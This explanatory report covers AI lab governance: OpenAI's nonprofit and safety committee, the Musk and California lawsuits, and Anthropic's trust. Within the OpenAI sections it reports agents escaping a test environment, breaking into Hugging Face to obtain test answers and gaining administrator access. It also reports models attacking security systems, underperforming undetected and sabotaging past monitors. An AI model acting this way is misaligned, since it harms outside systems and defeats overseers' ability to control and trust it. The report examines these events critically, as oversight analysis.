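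Shareholders who won such a vote could not choose the replacements. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors, and the nonprofit could appoint three others with the same views, or even reappoint the same people unless the bylaws forbid it. The power is therefore more useful for intimidating directors than for taking over the board. A director who expected to lose a prestigious seat for resisting investors might resist less, even if the replacement would probably resist just as much.

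### The same people on two boards

The nonprofit's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors matters only if the nonprofit is willing to use it, and when the recapitalization closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

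If OpenAI Group's directors approved a profitable lobbying campaign that damaged the mission, they could defend it as a reasonable balance of interests because the company is a PBC. Most of them also sit on the nonprofit's board, where they would have to consider whether the mission required them to replace OpenAI Group's board, including themselves. Not For Private Gain concludes that the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the business. The appointment power would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

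OpenAI says its nonprofit and its business share directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because people who sit on the business's board will learn more about the business, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they depended on management for information. But Kolter attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the same information as its directors, which shows that the nonprofit's directors could stay informed without also voting on the business's board.

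Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's brief dismissal is a partial counterexample, although the directors never presented it as a decision about safety. But the board that dismissed him did not also serve as the board of a company with shareholders, and the board that replaced it has not publicly overruled the business in a comparable way.

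To reduce the overlap, both attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a full director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year of the agreements.

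Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition of at least two such directors. It fits California's wording less well. The MOU called for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that someone already on the two boards would leave one of them, but OpenAI added a newcomer instead. It had also added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July. After these three appointments, nine of eleven directors were shared, compared with seven of eight before. *OpenAI Report Card* still counts the requirement as met, though only barely.

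Another condition requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Evidence from *Musk v. Altman* shows why that matters. Citing documents from the case, *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the MOU. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras, and OpenAI counts D'Angelo as an independent director. Their stakes do not prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI, which needs chips from some supplier.

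The MOU also requires shared directors to attend yearly training on their separate duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may help directors who are confused about which role they are acting in, but it cannot do much about a director who understands the conflict and favors the business.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose as a private citizen. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, but donors usually cannot sue over a completed gift. He asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025. He therefore had to rely on his own federal lawsuit, filed on 5 August 2024.

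Musk argued that his communications with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust that bound his money to the purpose they had agreed on. He accused the two men and OpenAI of breaching that trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised Musk it would remain only a nonprofit, and that he was suing to damage a competitor of xAI.

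In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before trial but offered to hold the trial sooner. The restructuring was complete by the time the trial began. Musk asked the court to undo it and to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). He wanted any damages to go to charity. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

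After three weeks of evidence, the result depended on when Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust started to run. He had three years to sue, so a claim that started to run before August 2021 was too late. OpenAI argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019, which would have put the deadline in 2022. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which would have put the deadline in 2026. He said that investment had removed the profit caps, but OpenAI kept them until the recapitalization. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the timing question herself because it depended on disputed facts (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

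On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She had already begun hearing evidence about what Musk might receive if he won.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. "Substantive" is partly right, because the jury must have rejected Musk's account of when his claims arose or when he should have known about them. The statement about Musk's stories goes too far, because the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports.

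The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached such a trust by creating the for-profit arm or accepting Microsoft's money, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. The verdict also did not settle whether the recapitalization was fair, and it does not prevent either attorney general from acting.

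Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (*Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Washington Examiner). His chances do not look good, because appeals courts rarely overturn a finding of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. If Musk won there, he would probably get another chance to argue his case rather than an immediate order to undo the recapitalization.

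The lawsuit let Musk demand documents and question witnesses, which exposed or much better documented Microsoft's profit target, the rising cap, the sworn accounts of Altman's dismissal and the executives' outside investments. Few donors could have paid for such a case, and Musk, who could, owned a rival company. The rivalry made him a determined plaintiff, but it also let OpenAI present a case about charitable assets as a commercial feud.

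### California's lawsuit of November 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

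The lawsuit shows Bonta was willing to take OpenAI to court, but it does not yet test charity law. He brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which he could also use against a company with no charitable mission. Any penalties the court imposed on the Foundation itself could come out of the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect.

The complaint also casts doubt on how much the MOU's regular meetings have achieved. OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations, but a year later his lawyers accused the company of answering their subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

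## The OpenAI committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can order the company to hold back a new model, whatever the delay costs. Its power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trustees, who can only choose directors. By December 2026, OpenAI had apparently never said publicly whether the committee had used this power.

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

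OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make safety recommendations, with Altman in charge. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* names two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as members. Because Altman was also the chief executive, the committee was a poor check on him. In September 2024 he left it, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, became its chair. The committee also finished its first review that month, and OpenAI promised to explain more of its safety work and look for more independent testing.

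The committee had four members just after the recapitalization, when O'Brien interviewed Kolter for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. All four were directors of the nonprofit, and all but Kolter must also have served on OpenAI Group's board.

Paul Christiano, an experienced evaluator of AI models, joined the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's AI testing office, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. If the committee's membership has not otherwise changed, three of its five members still help run the business whose releases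 they review.

### How a release decision works

OpenAI assesses new models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote for itself on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, hacking and models that escape human control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes who makes the decision. In outline, the steps are:

1. Staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
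2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
3. Altman, or someone acting for him, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The SSC can intervene.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how difficult the third and fourth steps can be. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have them, the first time it had given a model this rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

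OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for a release, and it had some strong evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

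Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. Given these results, a careful committee might have approved the release or asked for more time. OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient, but neither statement mentions the committee or names the person who made the final decision.

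The committee also depends on the staff who do the first assessment. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had, the month before, disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the MOU adds

Kolter told O'Brien that the October 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The agreements make those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI must keep the committee in the nonprofit and notify California's attorney general before materially changing its authority. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's MOU contain the main terms.

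Paragraph 8, the mission-only rule, bars OpenAI Group's directors from weighing shareholders' profits in safety and security decisions. It covers safety issues throughout OpenAI, not just releases. Read literally, it also bars them from counting the nonprofit's gains, because the nonprofit is a stockholder. That partly addresses the worry that the nonprofit's warrant rewards speed.

The rule excludes shareholders' profit as a goal, but directors can still consider revenue as a means to the mission. A director who accepts OpenAI's argument that its mission requires enormous sums could say that a profitable release serves the mission because it pays for safety research or stops a less careful rival from taking the lead. It would be hard to prove whether that director had the mission or shareholders' profit in mind.

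Paragraph 9 promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit and OpenAI Group were to put this right in a contract, and it must be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that OpenAI had not published the September 2024 document that apparently describes the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when the committee is short of time or information, because under the second arrangement a model is released if the committee does nothing.

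Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from serving on OpenAI Group's board, but the other members may all serve on it. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the recapitalization but does not guarantee that he will remain chair.

Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds and can loosen them. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Kolter described the committee's power more mildly than the MOU does, as the ability to "request delays".

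If the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, an attorney general could in principle intervene, but would first have to find out how the members reached their decision. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on the attorneys general to insist on written records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

### No intervention or no disclosure?

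Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. His refusal is not evidence that the committee had been inactive, since he would presumably have declined either way.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for future Astra versions longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. On 28 September it said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

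The committee could have ordered any of the release delays, and probably the training pauses too. Altman and his staff may instead have made all these decisions themselves, leaving the committee nothing to overrule. Or the committee may have asked for some of them privately and let OpenAI announce them as its own. Managers may also have acted early because they expected the committee to object, in which case its power had an effect without anyone using it.

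The first explanation requires the fewest assumptions. *Path to Astra* describes the summer's delays without mentioning the committee, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the September decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious after Hugging Face, including a state investigation and a wider industry push to slow down.

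Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and directors may speak more freely in private. But OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delayed or put conditions on each year without revealing anything about a particular model.

### The 2026 break-ins

The committee's power to halt a release could not have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from an internal test of hacking ability. The agents being tested broke into the platform to find the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. One of the models was a research prototype that it never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026).

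The MOU gives the committee oversight of OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing models as well as deploying them. That would include the conditions under which OpenAI tests its models.

Weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If they told nobody more senior, neither Altman nor the committee had a chance to disagree.

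The committee's role after the attack is better documented. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, and that staff were regularly briefing it on strict new controls that slowed research. OpenAI also planned to go over its findings with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. These statements show that the committee received information, but they do not describe any decision it made or indicate whether it had examined the testing environment before July.

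The California Attorney General's complaint describes similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It also describes agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Even if the committee handled the July review well, these cases suggest that the practices it was supposed to oversee had serious weaknesses.

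### The five indicators after a year

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain named five indicators that would show whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance its mission. A year later, OpenAI had clearly met only one.

| Indicator | Evidence by November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directors on both boards take their separate duties seriously | Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, with no known case of them overruling the business | Not shown |
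| The nonprofit appoints an independent director with relevant expertise | Christiano joined its board and the SSC | Met |
| The nonprofit appoints an independent, qualified chief executive | The announcement of Christiano's appointment quotes only him and the chair of both boards | Unclear |
| The SSC gets full-time staff and expert advisers | Christiano added expertise, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced any dedicated staff | Not shown |
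| OpenAI tells the public more | It published detailed safety findings, but little about the committee or the warrant | Partly met |

Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that OpenAI takes the committee seriously. The attorneys general had required OpenAI to add a second nonprofit-only director, but not to choose a critic of the industry or add a member to the SSC. Christiano has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. But he is only one member, and he joined after both the Hugging Face attack and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

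The committee has no known staff, which is probably a bigger weakness. A few part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of employees alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI described them as working with the company rather than for the committee.

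The committee should have enough money and access to get the help it needs. Under the MOU, OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit reasonable use of its employees, research and models free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree about what it needs. But these employees would be checking their own employer's work, so outside hires would be more independent.

OpenAI has been much more open about its models than about its governance. It voluntarily published unflattering results about Astra's ability to evade monitors, but in 2025 it did not answer CalMatters' questions about how its new safeguards would work. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker a year later that it was still "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires so little disclosure.

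### California's lawsuit and the MOU

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging among other things that it had failed to follow its internal policies. He is asking the court for civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to remedy the danger from its testing.

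The complaint does not cite the MOU as its legal basis, and Bonta probably did not need it. To use the agreement, he would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise, and most of the promises concern who holds power, not how securely OpenAI must run its tests.

His charge that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety still overlaps with the MOU, because OpenAI Group's directors would have broken the mission-only rule if they had weighed growth against the security of the tests. But the complaint is about OpenAI's internal culture, and evidence about that culture would not establish what the directors considered.

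Bonta could still bring a claim under the MOU. He reserved all his rights when he signed it, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco court where he filed this case. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked him to evaluate whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the MOU provide enough independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project.

Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had called the attack unprecedented. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That does not answer the complaint, which is about experiments that OpenAI ran without those safeguards.

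The two sides also describe the discovery of the attack differently. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had found the unusual activity. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed the activity but didn't understand what it was.

The lawsuit could reveal more about the committee than OpenAI has disclosed voluntarily. If the state obtains internal records, as Musk did in his case, they may show when the committee first learned of the June warning and how many of the other losses of control were reported to it.

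## Anthropic's trust and its power to choose directors

Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence a release only through the directors they choose. An earlier version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design in the meantime. Anthropic created the trust's special stock when it closed a funding round in May 2023.

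### From the trustees to a decision

The trustees' influence passes through several steps before it reaches a decision about a model:

1. The trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Terms last one year, so the trustees regularly have to decide whether to keep one another.
2. The trustees hold Class T stock, which carries no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters.
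3. The Class T stock elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorized seats on Anthropic's board.
4. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can dismiss him.

Anthropic's managers have some influence over who becomes a trustee. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. Managers can't veto a candidate this way, but they get an early chance to object to someone who would help choose the directors who supervise them.

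The trustees also have a right to information. They can ask Anthropic for anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, including staff time and other resources. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation as amended in September 2026: the handover of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Stein-Perlman (2024), who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, found in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an earlier version gave the trustees only five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the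 votes. He would have preferred notice of transfers as small as 2%, but said he didn't know how much that would burden the company.

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, spend more on safety or replace Dario Amodei. They have to persuade the directors, or remove some and elect people who will vote differently. Even a director the trustees elected is free to disagree with them.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That is accurate if it means through the directors. The notice rules that loops and Stein-Perlman describe give the trustees time to act, but no veto.

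### Planned and actual appointments

Anthropic planned for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. According to the definition in the certificate, which a reader quotes under Stein-Perlman's post, the trust would gain its majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The date turned out to be November 2024, so the board must have made that determination in about March 2024.

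The trust filled its seats much more slowly than it gained the right to them.

| Seats the trust could fill | When the right began | Director and date |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, May 2024 |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, by January 2026 |
| Three of five | November 2024 | Probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official, February 2026 |
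| Four of seven | After Anthropic enlarged its board | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, April 2026 |

When Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. This was more than a year ahead of the four-year limit Anthropic had set in 2023, but about 17 months after the trust gained the power to appoint a majority.

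Readers disagree about how Anthropic counted that majority. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), one reader recalls that the seat of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, passed from the common stockholders to the trust in November 2024, and that the trustees left her in it. If so, she may have been one of the four "trust-appointed" directors, and the trustees would have chosen only three people themselves. Working from the certificate as it stood in October 2026, loops puts both Amodeis in seats filled by common stockholders and assigns Liddell to the trust by elimination. That is the better evidence for October, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic meant in April.

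On either count, the majority lasted only 38 days. Kreps left the board on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, loops writes. The trustees could have elected a successor at once, but his seat was still empty on 7 October. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the Class T directors would be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which remains true even when one of their seats is empty.

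### What four votes out of seven can do

By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. The trust filled four of them, and common stockholders filled two, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, had elected the seventh director, Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in it.

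If a director proposed holding back a finished model for six months of testing and Dario Amodei opposed it, an ordinary majority would decide.

| Directors in office | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | All four trust-elected directors in favour, the other three against | Passes, 4 to 3 |
| Seven | One trust-elected director joins the other three | Fails, 3 to 4 |
| Six, with one trust seat empty | Three trust-elected directors in favour, three against | Tied; the chief executive breaks the tie and the proposal fails |
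| Six, with one trust seat empty | One of the other three joins the trust-elected directors | Passes, 4 to 2 |

When every seat is filled, four directors voting together can overrule both Amodeis and the investors' representative and appoint a new chief executive. But all four must agree, and the trustees may not find out until the vote that one of the four disagrees.

An empty seat on Anthropic's board is more damaging than it looks, because the chief executive can break ties. On most boards a tied proposal fails, so three directors out of six could block a management proposal to release a model. At Anthropic the chief executive could turn that tie into approval. From May 2026 until at least early October, Dario Amodei could therefore win any ordinary vote with the support of the two directors whom the trust had not elected.

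In a vote to dismiss him, he would presumably have a conflict of interest and be unable to break a tie. If he could still cast his own vote, the board would tie 3 to 3 and he would keep his job. If he had to abstain, the three trust-elected directors would win 3 to 2.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic's board split this way. The trust-elected directors may have agreed with management on everything important. Still, the trustees left the seat empty while Anthropic was preparing its listing, although one appointment would have restored their majority.

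### Turnover and expertise

Nine people had served as trustees by the time of the listing. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had been there since the beginning.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
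| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security research group | In office by October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
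| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

The trust should have five members but has apparently not had all five since Matheny left in December 2023. At one point in 2026, its only members were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. This probably doesn't mean that investors had voted to shrink the trust, because Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs was filling one of two open seats.

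Most of the departures have innocent explanations. Matheny wanted to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Cuéllar, however, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to the trust, it repeated that trustees have no financial stake in the company. But a trustee who might later want a senior job there has another kind of financial interest. Nobody has suggested that this affected anything Cuéllar did in his seven months as a trustee.

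The trust has also lost its specialists in AI safety. Stein-Perlman counted Matheny and Christiano as its two experts in the field, and worried in 2024 that the trust would replace them with people from other fields. In October 2026 none of the four trustees had made a career in AI safety research, though some had related knowledge. Fontaine works on national security, one of the fields Anthropic wanted the trust to cover, and Bernanke has endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Cuéllar, who had helped to lead California's working group on advanced AI models, was no longer a trustee by then.

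The four directors the trustees have chosen all run, founded or advised large organizations, and none is known for work on AI safety. When the trustees made their first appointment, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy was leaving the board, and Stein-Perlman regretted that no safety-focused director replaced him. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the prospectus, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was its lead independent director.

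Their experience elsewhere may suit them for part of this work. The head of a drug company is used to spending years testing a product that could make a lot of money if sold sooner. But neither committee member is well placed to find a mistake in Anthropic's technical evidence without outside help. The director who knows most about AI research is Dario Amodei, whom the others are supposed to supervise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

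That criticism matters less if the trustees mainly need to recognize an irresponsible chief executive or a reckless change of strategy, which people with experience of government and large institutions can do. It matters more in a dispute about whether a particular model is safe, where managers could overwhelm the board with technical detail. The trustees could use their right to Anthropic's resources to get advice, but any employee they consulted would work for those managers.

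### How stockholders could change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree to it;
- the trustees and the directors agree to it, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders approves it alone, under the "failsafe" that Anthropic announced in 2023.

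The size of the supermajority was secret until Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware in 2024. People often cite a figure of 85%, but this was only one of two routes. From November 2025, a year after the trust gained its right to a majority, a change to its powers under the certificate would need either:

- 85% of all voting power, leaving out the trust's own stock; or
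- 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock (which Anthropic sold in its first large funding round) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

Before then, the first route needed only 75%, and the second needed a simple majority of each group.

The second route could require far fewer votes than the first. Suppose the founders held 30% of the votes, other common stockholders 20%, Series A investors 10% and later investors 40%. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic had not published the real ones. The second route could then succeed with as little as 57.5% of the votes, made up of 22.5 points from the founders, 5 from Series A investors and 30 from later investors. Employees with common stock would have no say.

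Both routes probably required the founders' consent. The second needed three-quarters of their stock, and on the first they could block a change with just over 15% of all votes. So the thresholds protected the trust well against investors who wanted more profit than the founders did. They offered less protection if both the big investors and the founders, who run the company the trust is supposed to check, wanted to weaken it.

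The 2024 certificate, however, also required 75% of the board, or six of its seven directors, to approve any change to the trust's rights. At least three of the trust's four directors would have to agree, even if all three of the others were in favour. If they acted in time, the trustees could also remove any director who seemed likely to help stockholders weaken the trust.

Stein-Perlman found one article in the certificate that seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the trust while the Class T stock existed, and another that seemed to allow it above the thresholds. He said he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole. Two years later, loops found nothing in the amended certificate that let other stockholders override the trust. The trust's stock could become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes.

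If loops is right, the stockholders' power to override the trustees must come from the trust agreement, the contract that sets the trust's internal rules. Delaware does not require a trust to file that document, and Anthropic had not published it when loops wrote in October. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the agreement and the certificate use the same amendment procedures, so the thresholds in the agreement were probably close to those Stein-Perlman found. It's less clear whether the agreement also gives the board a say. If it doesn't, stockholders might be able to change the trust by amending the agreement, without the approval of the six directors they would need to change the certificate.

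Several other questions depend on unpublished contracts. Morley and colleagues did not specify how much stock a group must hold, or for how long, before it can sue to enforce the trust. The trust also seems to be a party to a separate voting agreement. Such agreements are common among investors in private companies, and the terms of this one may be harmless, but they could commit the trust to choosing directors in a certain way and so limit its only power.

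Anthropic confirmed in its October 2026 prospectus that the trust can remove the Class T directors as well as elect them. According to KSL, Anthropic also said that directors would still have to follow provisions about the company's public benefit purpose if the Class T stock ceased to exist or passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

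According to the prospectus, the trust has so much power over the board that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, even though the trust was meant to make the board more independent of management.

The most important disclosure was about who can overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz read the full filing and concluded that the founders and employees can do so together. The 2024 formula relied on classes of preferred stock and could hardly have survived the listing unchanged, but the new arrangement has the same weakness, because the people best placed to override the trust still run the company or work for it.

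### The argument over whether the trust was powerless

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that the public had no good reason to believe the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He pointed to the unspecified supermajority and to the stockholders' right to enforce the trust. He added that stockholders wouldn't have to use such powers, because trustees who feared losing their position might avoid a confrontation. He objected to Anthropic taking credit for the trust while keeping its terms secret, but did not claim that the trust should be all-powerful.

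He also took the secrecy as evidence that Anthropic was probably hiding something embarrassing, since publishing a percentage would do it almost no harm. This argument turned out to be weak. When he read the certificate, he found no major problems and called this "a small positive update". After looking further into who held which shares, he tentatively described the thresholds as "super reasonable". An independent source also told him that a right to enforce a purpose trust is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. He accepted this, but remained somewhat suspicious. Anthropic's secrecy about the trust agreement could have a similarly ordinary explanation.

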